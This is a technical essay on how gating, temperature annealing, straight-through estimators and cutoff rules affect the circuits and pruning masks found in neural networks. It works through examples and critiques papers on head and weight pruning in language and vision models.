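A cutoff on $\log\alpha$ has no fixed meaning until one knows the formula that produced the gate. In the version from Louizos and colleagues, the temperature divides both the noise and $\log\alpha$. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives the same formula, and so do Haider and colleagues. Bhaskar and colleagues write

$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{u}{1-u}+\log\alpha\right),\qquad \frac{1}{\beta}=\frac23 ,$$

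where the temperature scales only the noise. They also give the name "temperature" to $1/\beta$, so the noise shrinks by a third instead of growing by half.

As printed, this formula makes the chance of a non-zero gate $\sigma(1.5(\log\alpha+2.398))$. At $\log\alpha=-1$ that is 0.891, compared with 0.645 in the original version. The chance reaches one half at $\log\alpha=-2.40$, where the noise-free gate also becomes non-zero. Applying the −1.58 cutoff from Haider and colleagues to such a mask would remove components whose gates were non-zero in up to 77% of draws.

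Edge Pruning adds a complication because two gates control each edge. Bhaskar and colleagues first trained edge gates alone and found it hard to reach high sparsity. They then added a gate for each head or MLP, and multiplied each edge's gate by the gate of the component it comes from. If both gates are 0.7, their product is 0.49, so a cutoff of 0.5 keeps the edge when applied to each gate separately but removes it when applied to the product.

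In *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026) use the gate $z=\min(1,\max(0,\mu+\epsilon))$, where $\mu$ is the gate parameter and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. They argue that the heavy tails of the logistic noise in hard concrete gates make the gradients more variable. They keep a weight when $\mu>0$. With this gate, the noise-free value is above 0 exactly when the gate is usually non-zero, so the two criteria keep the same weights.

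The rule $\mu>0$ is a threshold, although the paper describes the method as reaching exact sparsity without a threshold afterwards. A weight with $\mu=0.2$ has a noise-free gate of 0.2 and is non-zero in about 66% of draws, but the rule rounds its gate up to 1. In an image classifier with frozen random weights, the method reached 88% accuracy after removing 90.5% of the weights, while an older method called edge-popup reached the same accuracy after removing half. Edge-popup selects weights by score and relies on an approximate gradient. The comparison therefore supports training with random soft gates, but doesn't test whether Gaussian noise works better than logistic noise.

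### What a lower temperature changes

Annealing does not need any noise. The gate is

$$m=\sigma(w/T),$$

where $w$ is the gate parameter and $T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$ this is an ordinary sigmoid gate. As $T$ falls, the curve becomes steeper and approaches a jump from 0 to 1 at $w=0$.

A parameter of $w=0.3$ gives a gate of 0.574 at $T=1$ and 0.953 at $T=0.1$. A parameter of $w=-0.2$ gives 0.450 and 0.119. The gates are much closer to 0 or 1 at $T=0.1$, but the selection is the same. At any temperature, a gate exceeds 0.5 exactly when $w$ is positive, and the order of the gates doesn't change. Lowering the temperature after training therefore doesn't change the circuit selected by a cutoff at 0.5 or by a fixed budget.

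Lowering the temperature shrinks the discretisation gap, but this can be misleading because the soft mask may only have become as bad as the hard one. In the shared-work example, the three identical heads have gates of 0.317, which round to an empty circuit. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 without further training pushes each gate to about 0.0005. The circuit is still empty, but the soft error rises from 0.0025 to 0.997, so the gap falls from nearly 1 to about 0.003.

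Only further training at the lower temperature can change the selection. Suppose the three heads instead have gates of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20, which also add up to the best total of 0.95. A cutoff at 0.5 keeps none of them. Halving the temperature moves the gates to 0.40, 0.16 and 0.06, and the output falls to 0.62. Training in small gradient steps then raises the gates to restore the output. At these values, a gate closer to 0.5 moves more in each step, so the leading head gets most of the increase. The gates reach about 0.63, 0.25 and 0.07, and the cutoff now keeps exactly one head, which is the best circuit.

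This works because one head's gate was larger than the others. If all three gates are equal, they fall together when the temperature falls and rise back to 0.317 each time training resumes.

A sigmoid gate can take any value between 0 and 1 at any temperature, since a smaller $T$ only requires a proportionally smaller $w$. Lowering the temperature therefore doesn't change the lowest loss a soft mask can reach, and it leaves a poor soft optimum at the same mask values. Annealing works only if $w$ shrinks too slowly to keep the gates half-open as $T$ falls.

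The volume-control example shows what can happen when they fail to follow. The gate of the head that writes 2 starts at 0.5, the other head's gate is closed, and the temperature is 0.05. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 first moves $w$ from 0 to −0.05, which drops the gate to 0.27. The slope is now so steep that the next step takes $w$ to about 0.64 and the gate to almost exactly 1. After that, each step moves $w$ back by only about 0.00002. The gate is effectively binary, but the circuit contains only the positive head and has an objective of 1.1, compared with 0.2 for the pair. The size of one step determined which circuit was selected, regardless of which was better.

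### Gates that freeze too early

The slope of the gate determines how strongly training can still move it:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial w}=\frac{m(1-m)}{T}.$$

| Gate parameter | Slope at $T=1$ | Slope at $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w=0.3$ | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| $w=1$ | 0.197 | 0.00045 |

As the temperature falls from 1 to 0.1, the slope of the undecided gate nearly doubles, while the gate whose parameter is 1 loses more than 99% of its slope. For any parameter $w$, the slope peaks when $T$ is about $0.65|w|$ and has almost vanished when $T$ reaches $|w|/10$. Annealing therefore fixes the components one after another, starting with those whose parameters are furthest from 0.

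That order is helpful if the early decisions are right but harmful if a component's value depends on later ones. In the name task, a backup head for the main name-copying heads may look useless while those heads are open, and its parameter may drift to −1. If the size penalty later closes the main heads at a temperature of 0.1, the backup head's gate will have almost no slope, so training can hardly reopen it.

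The optimiser affects when gates freeze. With plain gradient descent, a slope 400 times smaller gives a step 400 times smaller. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so small but steady gradients still produce steps of normal length. This delays freezing until the gradients are smaller than the stabilising constant in Adam's formula. A temperature schedule tuned with one optimiser may freeze gates at quite different times with another.

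### Choosing the start, the end and the shape

Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, give an early example of a complete schedule. They trained the weights of image classifiers together with gates of the form $\sigma(\beta s)$, where $s$ is the gate parameter and $\beta$ is one over the temperature. Over training, $\beta$ rose exponentially from 1 to a final value. A final value of 500, or a temperature of 0.002, was enough to make the gates binary to within numerical precision. At the end they kept only the weights with a positive $s$, which gives a hard mask even if some gates are not fully binary.

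The shape of the schedule matters as much as its end points. For a temperature that falls from 1 to 0.002, different shapes reach 0.1 and 0.01 at very different times:

| Shape of the schedule | Share of training before $T=0.1$ | Share before $T=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1/T$ rises at a constant rate | 2% | 20% |
| $T$ falls exponentially | 37% | 74% |
| $T$ follows half a cosine wave | 80% | 94% |
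| $T$ falls at a constant rate | 90% | 99% |

A gate whose parameter stays near 1 loses almost all its slope by $T=0.1$, which effectively freezes it. Raising $1/T$ at a constant rate freezes such a gate almost at once, before the mask has had much training. When $T$ instead falls at a constant rate, the gate can still change for 90% of training, but gates with parameters of very different sizes then freeze in a short final stretch. Lowering $T$ exponentially spreads the freezing more evenly, because each tenfold drop takes the same amount of time.

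The starting temperature has to suit the starting parameters. If every gate begins at 0.9, then $w/T$ is 2.2 and the slope is $0.09/T$. At $T=1$, $w$ is 2.2 and the slope is 0.09, which is large enough for the gate to move. With the same $w$ at $T=0.2$, the slope is less than 0.0001, and the mask may stay near the full model only because its gates cannot close.

The final temperature should be low enough to leave few gates far from both 0 and 1. A gate with parameter $w$ is within 0.01 of 0 or 1 when $|w|$ is at least 4.6 times $T$. This requires $|w|$ to be at least 0.46 at a final temperature of 0.1, but only 0.009 at 0.002. Because lowering the temperature moves gates closer to 0 or 1 without any training, the number of gates near those values is not enough to judge a schedule. The number of gate parameters that change sign after annealing begins is more informative. If none do, a cutoff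 at 0.5 before annealing would have given the same circuit.

Savarese and colleagues also ran into early freezing. Their method works in rounds, and they reset $\beta$ to 1 at the start of each round because a large value would leave almost no gradient. They returned the parameters of the surviving weights to at most their starting value, so that later rounds could still remove them. They multiplied negative parameters by the final $\beta$. A parameter of −0.05 at $\beta=500$ becomes −25, which keeps the gate shut even after $\beta$ is reset to 1. A weight removed by mistake therefore has little chance of coming back.

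They preferred this deterministic approach to random gates because a randomly masked network's output changes from one pass to the next, and because the noise-free mask used after training can differ in size and performance from the masks seen during training. They also cite a finding from *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* that hard concrete gates could not make a residual network sparse without reducing its accuracy to chance. That failure does not carry over directly to circuit discovery. It occurred in image networks whose weights were trained at the same time as the gates, whereas circuit discovery keeps the weights fixed, and Bhaskar and colleagues and Haider and colleagues have since used hard concrete gates to find small, faithful circuits.

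### Combining noise with annealing

The Gumbel-sigmoid gate combines random noise with a temperature. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, use it in DiscoGP, the method that masks both edges and weights. They draw two random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ between 0 and 1 and compute

$$s=\sigma\!\left(\frac{l-\ln(\ln U_1/\ln U_2)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $l$ is the gate parameter and $\tau$ is the temperature. The noise looks different from that of the hard concrete gate but has the same logistic distribution. The difference is that nothing stretches or clips the result, so $s$ never reaches exactly 0 or 1.

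A lower temperature pushes individual draws toward 0 or 1, even if training has not settled on keeping or removing the component. At $l=0$, 80% of draws lie between 0.1 and 0.9 when $\tau=1$, but only 11% do when $\tau=0.1$. A plain sigmoid gate with a parameter of 0 would stay at 0.5 at both temperatures. The chance that $s$ exceeds 0.5 is $\sigma(l)$ at every temperature, so at $l=0$ and a low temperature, the component is nearly absent in about half of the draws and nearly fully present in the rest. Only the parameter $l$ shows whether training has settled on keeping or removing it. DiscoGP makes the draws fully binary during training by thresholding each one at 0.5, with a straight-through gradient.

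Noise also helps keep gates from freezing. With $l=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, the average slope is about 0.20, compared with 0.00045 for the plain sigmoid. The noise regularly moves even a gate that is fairly close to 0 or 1 back to the middle of its range, where it can respond to changes in $l$. But the noise also makes the gradients uneven. With $l=0$ at the same temperature, about 77% of draws have a slope below 0.1, while a few reach 2.5, so training has to average over more draws to find the right direction.

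For hard concrete gates, annealing can change which components are selected, even without training. Under the "usually non-zero" rule, the cutoff on $\log\alpha$ is $-2.398\beta$, which moves from −1.60 to −0.24 as the temperature falls from 2/3 to 0.1. A component with $\log\alpha = -1$ is non-zero in 64.5% of draws at the higher temperature and 31.9% at the lower one, so the rule keeps it at first and later removes it. Anyone who anneals $\beta$ has to compute this cutoff from the final temperature. The noise-free gate of Louizos and colleagues does not depend on the temperature, so its cutoffs at −2.40 and 0 do not change.

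### Raising the sparsity target gradually

A different kind of annealing leaves the temperature alone and slowly tightens the limit on size. Bhaskar and colleagues add the term

$$\lambda_1(t-s)+\lambda_2(t-s)^2$$

to the loss, where $s$ is now the share of edges removed and $t$ is the target share. Gradient descent adjusts the gates to lower the loss, while gradient ascent adjusts $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to raise it. As long as the mask removes fewer edges than the target, $\lambda_1$ keeps growing, and so does the pressure to close gates. The target itself rises at a constant rate from 0 to its final value.

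Starting the target at 0 gives the divergence term time to separate useful edges from useless ones while most of the model is still intact. Applying the full target from the first step would close edges before training had shown much about their usefulness. Runs usually settle slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues advise setting $t$ above 1. Sparsity cannot exceed 1, but the higher target keeps pushing the mask towards higher sparsity.

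A mask can reach its target while its gates are still random, and rounding them can then change the size of the circuit. Suppose a mask over 1,000 edges removes 90% of them in expectation, leaving an average of 100 gates open per draw. It could have 100 gates that are always open, 125 that are each open in 80% of draws, or 1,000 that are each open in 10%. Keeping only the edges whose gates are usually open would give a circuit of 100 edges, 125 edges or none, respectively. Haider and colleagues don't set a target. They choose a fixed weight for the size penalty after a few trial runs, so they learn the size of the circuit only after training.

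A rising target can also cause early decisions that are hard to reverse. In the original hard concrete formula, a gate with $\log\alpha=-5$ is non-zero in about 3% of draws. Unlike a frozen sigmoid gate, it can still reopen through noise, but only those draws provide information about the component's usefulness.

### Soft top-k and the evidence on schedules

Another approach builds the budget into the gates. Książek, Suszyński and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, select heads with LapSum, a smooth version of keeping the $k$ highest scores. Each head has a trained score $r_i$, and its gate is

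$$p_i=F\!\left(\frac{r_i-b}{T}\right),\qquad F(x)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12e^{x}&x\le0\\[2pt]1-\tfrac12e^{-x}&x>0\end{cases}$$

where the method chooses $b$ so that the gates add up to exactly $k$. For scores of 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and a budget of two, $b$ is 0.5. At $T=0.5$ the gates are 0.82, 0.59, 0.41 and 0.18, and at $T=0.05$ they are 1.00, 0.93, 0.07 and 0.00. Both sets add up to two.

Because the gates' total is fixed, raising one head's score lowers the other heads' gates. The heads therefore compete directly and no size penalty is needed, but some ties can remain. With a budget of one, three heads with equal scores each have a gate of 1/3 at any temperature.

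Lowering the temperature again leaves the ranking unchanged, so the top $k$ heads stay the same. The set of heads above a cutoff of 0.5 can change, because $b$ also depends on the temperature. With scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 and a budget of one, the highest gate is 0.48 at $T=1$, so the cutoff would keep no head, and 0.99 at $T=0.1$, so it would keep one. Keeping the $k$ highest scores is therefore the natural way to round such a mask, and Książek and colleagues do this.

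They train with soft gates for a number of epochs, then fix the top $k$ heads and continue training without the others. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, the larger of their two models kept 80.6% accuracy with 24 of its 144 heads, compared with 84.1% for the full model. In most of their experiments, they froze the attention weights but kept training the rest of the network, which could therefore adapt to the loss of the removed heads. The weights of a circuit in a fixed language model can't adapt this way, so these results provide little evidence of how much rounding alone would reduce performance.

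Their tuning runs provide some of the more detailed recent evidence on schedules. They varied the start, end, length and shape of the annealing, and the number of epochs over which the budget fell from all heads to 24. For fine-tuning on ImageNet, both models trained with soft gates for 20 epochs, and each had more than 200 search trials. The best run for the smaller model lowered the temperature from about 3.6 to 0.002 over nine epochs, starting almost immediately. For the larger model, the best run lowered it from about 1.3 to 0.0004 in a single epoch, starting roughly halfway through. Both runs lowered the temperature exponentially, which the paper calls geometric, and reduced the budget gradually, over four and eight epochs.

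On a smaller image dataset, CIFAR-100, the best fine-tuning run for the smaller model had an annealing length of zero epochs. The paper lists "cosine" as the best schedule shape for that run, but the shape is meaningless when the annealing length is zero.

Both ImageNet runs used an exponential fall, which fits the table above, where that shape spreads decisions over training. This is still weak evidence for the shape itself, because the search also changed learning rates, starting temperatures and the budget schedule, and a best run does not show how much worse it would have been with another shape. The lengths also differed, at one epoch and nine epochs, which gives no reason to expect one schedule to suit every model. A direct test would vary only the schedule and compare the rounded masks at the same number of components.

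## Training with hard gates: straight-through estimators

Even with good annealing, gates have fractional values for much of training, which creates blends that no circuit can produce. Setting every gate to exactly 0 or 1 before each run of the model avoids this, so the loss always measures a real circuit, but a gate set this way has no useful gradient.

### A gradient for a step function

A hard gate is a step function of its parameter $w$, equal to 1 when $w$ is above 0 and 0 otherwise. Raising $w$ from 0.3 to 0.31 leaves the gate at 1. The gate's slope is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies the slope of the loss by the slope of the gate, so every gate parameter gets a gradient of 0 and never changes.

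*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) compares several ways around this. One treats each gate as a coin flip, as described earlier, and uses $(h-p)L$ as the gradient, where $h$ is the sampled gate, $p$ is its probability of being 1 and $L$ is the loss. This estimate is unbiased but noisy, because every gate's gradient is computed from the same loss value.

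The straight-through estimator uses the step function in the forward pass but treats it as the identity function in the backward pass, so the gradient that arrives at the gate passes unchanged to the gate parameter. Bengio and colleagues credit the estimator to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and describe it as clearly biased. They note that its sign is right for a single layer of step-function units but not guaranteed once the gradient passes through more layers.

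Bengio and colleagues tested the methods on handwritten digits, in a network whose 2,000 gates were each meant to be open 10% of the time. The straight-through version had a test error of 1.39%, compared with 1.89% for the unbiased estimator and 1.60% for the best network without random gates. This was one small experiment, and the rest of the network trained along with the gates. The final network used gates without noise, so it also needed a rounding step. A cutoff of 0.5 opened the wrong share of gates, so they tuned the cutoff until 10% were open.

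### One forward and one backward pass

Mask-training code usually writes the estimator in one line:

$$m=\text{hard}(w)+\text{soft}(w)-\text{stopgrad}(\text{soft}(w)).$$

The function stopgrad returns its input unchanged in the forward pass, but its output is treated as a constant in the backward pass. The two soft terms therefore cancel in the forward pass, leaving the hard gate. In the backward pass, the hard term is flat and the stopped term is constant, so the gradient comes only from the remaining soft term.

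For example, in the constructed model with two heads, the positive head writes 2, the negative head writes −1, and the target output is 1. Let their gate parameters be 0.3 and −0.3, and let the soft gate be a sigmoid at temperature 1.

1. The soft gates are 0.574 and 0.426, so a cutoff at 0.5 gives hard gates of 1 and 0.
2. The model runs with only the positive head. Its output is 2 and its squared error is 1.
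3. The error rises by 2 for each unit of output. Multiplying by what each head writes gives gate gradients of +4 for the positive head and −2 for the negative one.
4. Both soft gates have a slope of 0.244, so the parameter gradients are +0.98 and −0.49.
5. A learning rate of 0.1 moves the parameters to about 0.20 and −0.25, and both gates keep their values for the next run.

The negative head receives a gradient even though its gate is closed. The gradient for any gate depends on the difference between the head's output and its replacement, and the software can compute both regardless of which one it passes on, so training can reopen a closed gate.

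Yu and colleagues use the same stop-gradient form in *SafeSeek*, with a cutoff such as 0.5. They start every gate near 1 so training begins from the unmodified model.

### Why gates flip back and forth

The gradient describes a very small change to a gate, but a hard gate can only change by a full unit. In the two-head model, the change that the gradient predicts for a full flip is often badly wrong:

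| Heads kept | Flip | Predicted change in error | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive only | close the positive head | −4 | 0 |
| positive only | open the negative head | −2 | −1 |
| neither | open the positive head | −4 | 0 |
| neither | open the negative head | +2 | +3 |
| both | close the positive head | 0 | +4 |
| both | close the negative head | 0 | +1 |

The prediction is too low in every row, by 4 for the positive head and by 1 for the negative one, which are the squares of the values the heads write. Squared error curves upward as a gate changes, so the gradient's straight-line prediction lies below it. For any loss that curves upward in the gate, the estimator underestimates the loss after a flip.

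The starting parameters then determine whether training finds the best circuit, which keeps both heads. Suppose the identity version is used with a learning rate of 0.1 and, for now, no size penalty. If the parameters start at 0.6 and −0.1, the gradients are +4 and −2, and one step moves the parameters to 0.2 and 0.1. Both gates are now open, so the error and its gradient are 0 and training stops at the best circuit.

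If the parameters start at 0.3 and −0.3, the same gradients move both to −0.1. The positive head closes while the negative head is still closed, so the output is 0 and the gradients reverse to −4 and +2. The next step returns the parameters to 0.3 and −0.3. The positive head therefore switches on and off forever, and the error is 1 at every step.

A smaller learning rate only makes the swings smaller. At 0.01, the positive head's parameter ends up alternating between 0.02 and −0.02, while the negative head's stays near −0.15. With small steps, training finds the pair only if the negative head's parameter starts less than half as far from 0 as the positive head's.

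With a size penalty of 0.1 per open gate, training fails even from the good start. Once both heads are open, the error's gradient is zero, so only the penalty acts and both parameters fall by 0.01 per step. Closing the negative head would raise the loss by 0.9, but the gradient does not reflect this. After about nine steps, the negative head's gate closes, and the gates start flipping again.

Eventually the negative head stays shut and the positive head is open in 48.75% of steps, which matches the gate of 0.4875 that the best soft mask gave it. They match because the gradient of a squared error is linear in the gate, so a gate that is fully open in 48.75% of steps receives the same average gradient as one held at 0.4875. The volume-control problem from soft masks has returned in the form of a gate that keeps switching between open and shut, and the reported circuit depends on the step at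 which training stops.

### What the choice of surrogate changes

The soft function that supplies the slope is called the surrogate. Bengio and colleagues tried multiplying the gradient by the sigmoid's slope but got better results without this step. In mask papers, "identity" can also have a different meaning; in *SafeSeek*, for example, it applies only between the hard gate and the soft gate, so the soft gate's own slope still affects the update to its parameter.

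With a sigmoid surrogate, the extra factor is the soft gate's slope, $m(1-m)/T$. It is always positive, so it never changes the direction a parameter moves, but it affects which gate flips first. Suppose the two-head model starts at 0.6 and −0.4, with no size charge and small steps. Under the identity surrogate, the positive head closes first and the flipping begins. Under a sigmoid at temperature 0.1, the starting slopes are 0.025 for the positive head and 0.18 for the negative one, so the positive head barely moves while the negative head opens, and training reaches the state with both heads open.

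The sigmoid helps here because the gate far from the cutoff happened to be right. It would also hold a wrong gate in place, which is the early freezing described for annealed soft masks. Adam can also remove much of the difference between the surrogates, because under steady gradients it moves both parameters at about the same speed. The gate nearest the cutoff then tends to flip first whichever surrogate is used.

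With a Gumbel-sigmoid surrogate, each gate is open in some runs and closed in others, but the sampling noise alone doesn't remove the bias. If the backward pass uses the identity, the average gradient in the two-head model equals the gradient of a soft mask whose values are the gates' probabilities of being open, so training again moves toward 0.4875.

The sigmoid slope changes this at low temperatures, because it is close to zero except in draws where the noisy parameter lands near the cutoff. About half of those draws fall on each side, so the average gradient weights the slope with the gate open and the slope with the gate closed equally. For the positive head on its own, these slopes are +4 and −4, which average to 0, the true effect of opening that head. For the negative head, with the positive one open, they are 0 and −2, which average to −1, again the true effect.

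This cancellation is exact only for a squared error and a temperature near 0. With other losses, the average of the two end slopes only approximates the effect of a flip. The smaller bias also comes with the uneven gradients described earlier.

### Exactly 32 heads in every run

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used hard gates to find heads that affect whether a model reports a change to its own internal state. Each prompt lists ten candidate words. In some runs, the researchers add a vector representing a concept to the model's internal state at one of the ten positions, without changing the text. The model has to name the position or answer "none".

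They trained two masks. In both, a gate of 1 replaces a head's output instead of keeping it. The first mask was trained to make the model answer "none" in a run with an added vector, by replacing the chosen heads' outputs with those from an unmodified run. The second was trained to make the model report a change that never happened, by putting the chosen heads' outputs from a run with the added vector into an unmodified run.

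Each candidate head has a soft score $\sigma(w/T)$, where $w$ is its gate parameter and $T$ is the temperature. The hard mask sets the $k$ highest scores to 1 and all others to 0, and the backward pass uses the soft scores through the stop-gradient formula. The gate parameters start near 0 with a standard deviation of 0.001, so the first selection is nearly random. At a learning rate of 0.003, Adam's first step moves each parameter by more than this standard deviation. Only the gate parameters are trained, and the temperature falls geometrically from 1.0 to 0.1 over two epochs.

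Fixing $k$ removes both the need for a size penalty and the slow drift that closed a useful gate in the two-head model. It also ties the gates together, because one head can enter the set only if another leaves. The backward pass omits this link, since each soft score depends only on its own parameter. If the gradient raises every score by the same amount, the selection doesn't change. The smooth top-k gates of Książek and colleagues avoid this because their sum is fixed.

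With $k=32$, the masks had large effects on test prompts:

| Model | Answer measured | Unmodified run | 32 heads replaced | Run that supplied the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | "none" | 37.7% | 81.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | "none" | 25.3% | 60.7% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3-12B | "none" | 23.8% | 80.7% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | a position | 10.6% | 41.8% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | a position | 37.2% | 69.3% | 74.7% |
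| Gemma 3-12B | a position | 12.2% | 62.6% | 76.2% |

Replacing 32 heads (2.8% to 4.2% of each model's total) closed 85% to 94% of the gap when suppressing reports and 60% to 86% when inducing them. These figures are averages over six ways of labelling the positions, although Zou and colleagues selected the heads using only one. On validation data, the trained masks also beat random sets of 32 heads from the same layers.

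The weaker results for inducing reports may partly reflect a slight difference between the model used in training and the one tested, which hard gates do not address. That mask was hard throughout, but while training it the researchers also forced a few later heads to attend to the right position, and they did not do this at test time.

The two masks share 16 to 18 heads in each model, while two random sets of 32 heads would share about five in Qwen and eight in the other models. This suggests that the search finds heads with a real role in reporting. The overlap does not show how much the selection depends on where the search starts, because the two masks were trained with different objectives.

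### Keeping the best mask instead of the last

If gates can flip until the end of training, the last mask may be poor. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, therefore score the hard mask at every step and keep the best-scoring one. They wanted to know whether removing heads that a model doesn't need for ordinary text would also stop it from reciting passages of its training data.

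A head stays when its soft gate $\sigma(w)$ is above 0.5, and the backward pass uses the slope of the sigmoid. Every gate parameter $w$ starts at 5.0, where the soft gate is about 0.99. The loss penalises the masked model only when it predicts text worse than the full model, and adds a small penalty for each soft gate. When the masked model does at least as well on a batch, only the gate penalty acts, and it pushes every gate towards closing.

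Training runs for 1,000 steps on batches of eight sequences, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.01. Under a steady gradient, AdamW moves a parameter by about 0.01 per step, so a gate needs roughly 500 steps to fall from 5.0 to the cutoff. The search for a good hard mask may therefore happen mostly in the second half of training.

The mask chosen on Wikipedia text removed 729 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, fell from 10.08 to 9.16 on a separate part of the same dataset. Removing 729 random heads instead raised it to 146.82. Given the first 32 tokens of passages it had memorised, the full model reproduced the next 32 exactly for 5,540 passages, and the pruned model did so for 473.

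These results show that training found heads the model could do without on this text. The rule for picking the mask is less reliable because it compares scores from different batches of only eight sequences. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro divide the masked model's loss by the full model's loss on the same batch, which cancels some of the difference between easy and hard batches, but chance still affects which mask is picked.

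A mask can get the lowest single-batch score by luck. Suppose 500 masks all match the full model, with a true ratio of 1.00, and their single-batch scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest score would average about 0.97, a 3% improvement that isn't real. If one more mask had a true ratio of 0.99, it would have only about a 3% chance of getting the lowest score. Successive masks in a real run are often similar, which reduces the effective number of candidates, but luck can still affect which mask scores lowest.

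The improvement to 9.16 was measured on text that played no part in the selection, so this luck doesn't explain it. But the rule may have missed a better mask. It also ignores size, so the number 729 depends on which mask happened to score best on its batch. Scoring the best few masks again on one larger set would reduce both problems with little extra computation.

### Evidence for soft gates from weight pruning

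Both head studies compare their masks with random heads, a weak baseline, and neither shows that hard gates did better than soft gates would have. *Reservoir of Importance* (Dinh, Ta and colleagues, 2026) compares the two directly on a different problem, removing individual weights from language models. The method keeps exactly two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that some graphics chips can run faster.

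Each weight has a trained score. At every step, the method uses Gumbel-top-k sampling, which adds random noise to the scores and chooses two weights from each group. The soft version gives each weight a fractional share, and the shares in a group add up to two. The straight-through version uses the hard choice in the forward pass and the gradient of the fractional shares in the backward pass. Both versions end with a hard mask.

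| Model | Unpruned perplexity | Soft training | Straight-through training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.59 | 21.27 | 30.58 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.32 | 19.37 | 23.57 |

The straight-through version was clearly worse on both models, which Dinh and colleagues attribute to the bias of its gradients. (Their results table gives the last figure as 23.75, not 23.57.) From the smaller model to the larger, the gap in average accuracy on question-answering and similar tests grows from 1.9 to 2.8 percentage points, while the perplexity gap shrinks from 9.3 to 4.2. Their statement that the gap widens on the larger model is therefore true only of accuracy.

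Soft training probably lost little in rounding because its gates were nearly hard by the end. The temperature fell from 1.0 to 0.05 over the first 1,500 of 2,000 steps, and a second setting reduced the influence of the noise over the same period. On the 1.5B model, the soft version reached perplexities of about 27 when the temperature fell linearly and 21 to 22 when it fell exponentially. Dinh and colleagues chose their schedule based on the soft version's results, so a schedule tuned for the straight-through version might have closed part of the gap between the two.

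Dinh and colleagues froze the model's weights, as circuit discovery does, and trained only the mask. Their result still may not carry over to circuit discovery, because their mask is much larger. For the 1.5B model, it has 1.3 billion trained scores and removes half of the weights in the masked layers. A mask over the heads of Llama 3.1-8B has at most 1,024 gates, and Zou and colleagues considered only 128 of those, in four neighbouring layers.

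This matters because the gradient for an early gate passes through every later layer, and hard choices in those layers change it. Bengio and colleagues warned that in this situation even the gradient's sign may be wrong. Such errors build up less with a small head mask in a few neighbouring layers, whereas an edge mask over a whole model may behave more like weight pruning. The result is a good reason to try annealed soft gates as well, but it doesn't show which kind of gate will work better for a given head mask. To find out, one would train both kinds on the same heads with the same $k$ and compare the final hard sets.

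### When the reported set is not the trained one

Hard gates remove the mismatch between soft and hard masks only if the researcher reports a mask used in training. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) trained hard gates but then added a rounding step. They searched Llama 3.1-8B for heads that make it repeat an irrelevant earlier answer. For instance, after "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", the model becomes more likely to name Tokyo as the capital of China.

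Their search uses the Gumbel-sigmoid surrogate with hard gates in the forward pass, where a gate of 1 sets a head's output to zero. They then rank the heads by gate parameter and take the top 80, rather than reporting a hard mask from training, so the model may never have run in training with exactly those 80 heads removed. They chose 80 by weighing how well the removal worked on held-out prompts against the harm on ordinary prompts.

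The number of heads removed made a large difference. For the heads found on a mixture of all relation types, removing the top 20 restored 21% of the preference for the right answer lost to the distracting sentence. Removing 40 restored 72%, and removing 80 restored 146%, making the preference stronger than it was originally.

Ranking makes some sense with random gates, because a higher parameter means training removed the head more often. With hard gates and no noise, two open gates with parameters 0.1 and 3.0 have the same effect on the model. The difference reflects how the optimiser moved them and is weak evidence about which head matters more.

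The starting values and the random draws still affect the result too. Zheng and Shi repeated a smaller version of their study with three random seeds. Each time, heads found on one kind of relation also worked better than average on related kinds, but the advantage varied from 0.07 to 0.28 on their recovery scale, where 1 means fully undoing the distraction.

Different runs can also end with different heads because the model contains several valid circuits. Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most nontrivial problems have several minimal sufficient sets, meaning sets that work but fail if any member is removed. Their method proposes whole hard sets without using surrogate gradients. It tests each set and rewards one that passes for what it adds to the others in its group. They applied it to logic problems, chemical reactions and circuits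 in Qwen3-1.7B.

On logic problems small enough that every minimal set can be listed, the method recovered most of them, while methods that score each proposal separately found at most a quarter. Circuits are harder because adding a component to a working set can break it. Tsui and colleagues therefore count a circuit only if it passes the test and removing any single component makes it fail. The same check can help interpret two straight-through runs that disagree. If both sets pass, they may be genuine alternatives, but a set that still works without one of its heads includes an unnecessary head.

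## Choosing the cutoff or the number of components

A mask that was hard throughout training can be reported as is. Any other mask is a list of scores, and the researcher has to decide where to cut it off. Five rules are common: a fixed cutoff, matching the soft mask's size, a stated budget, a loss target, and a sweep over many sizes.

The rules can give quite different circuits from the same scores. In a constructed example, six heads finish training with scores of 0.97, 0.91, 0.45, 0.42, 0.38 and 0.07, and the soft mask has a loss of 0.07. The table gives the loss after keeping the highest-scoring heads at full strength and ablating the others.

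| Heads kept | Lowest score kept | Loss | Discretisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

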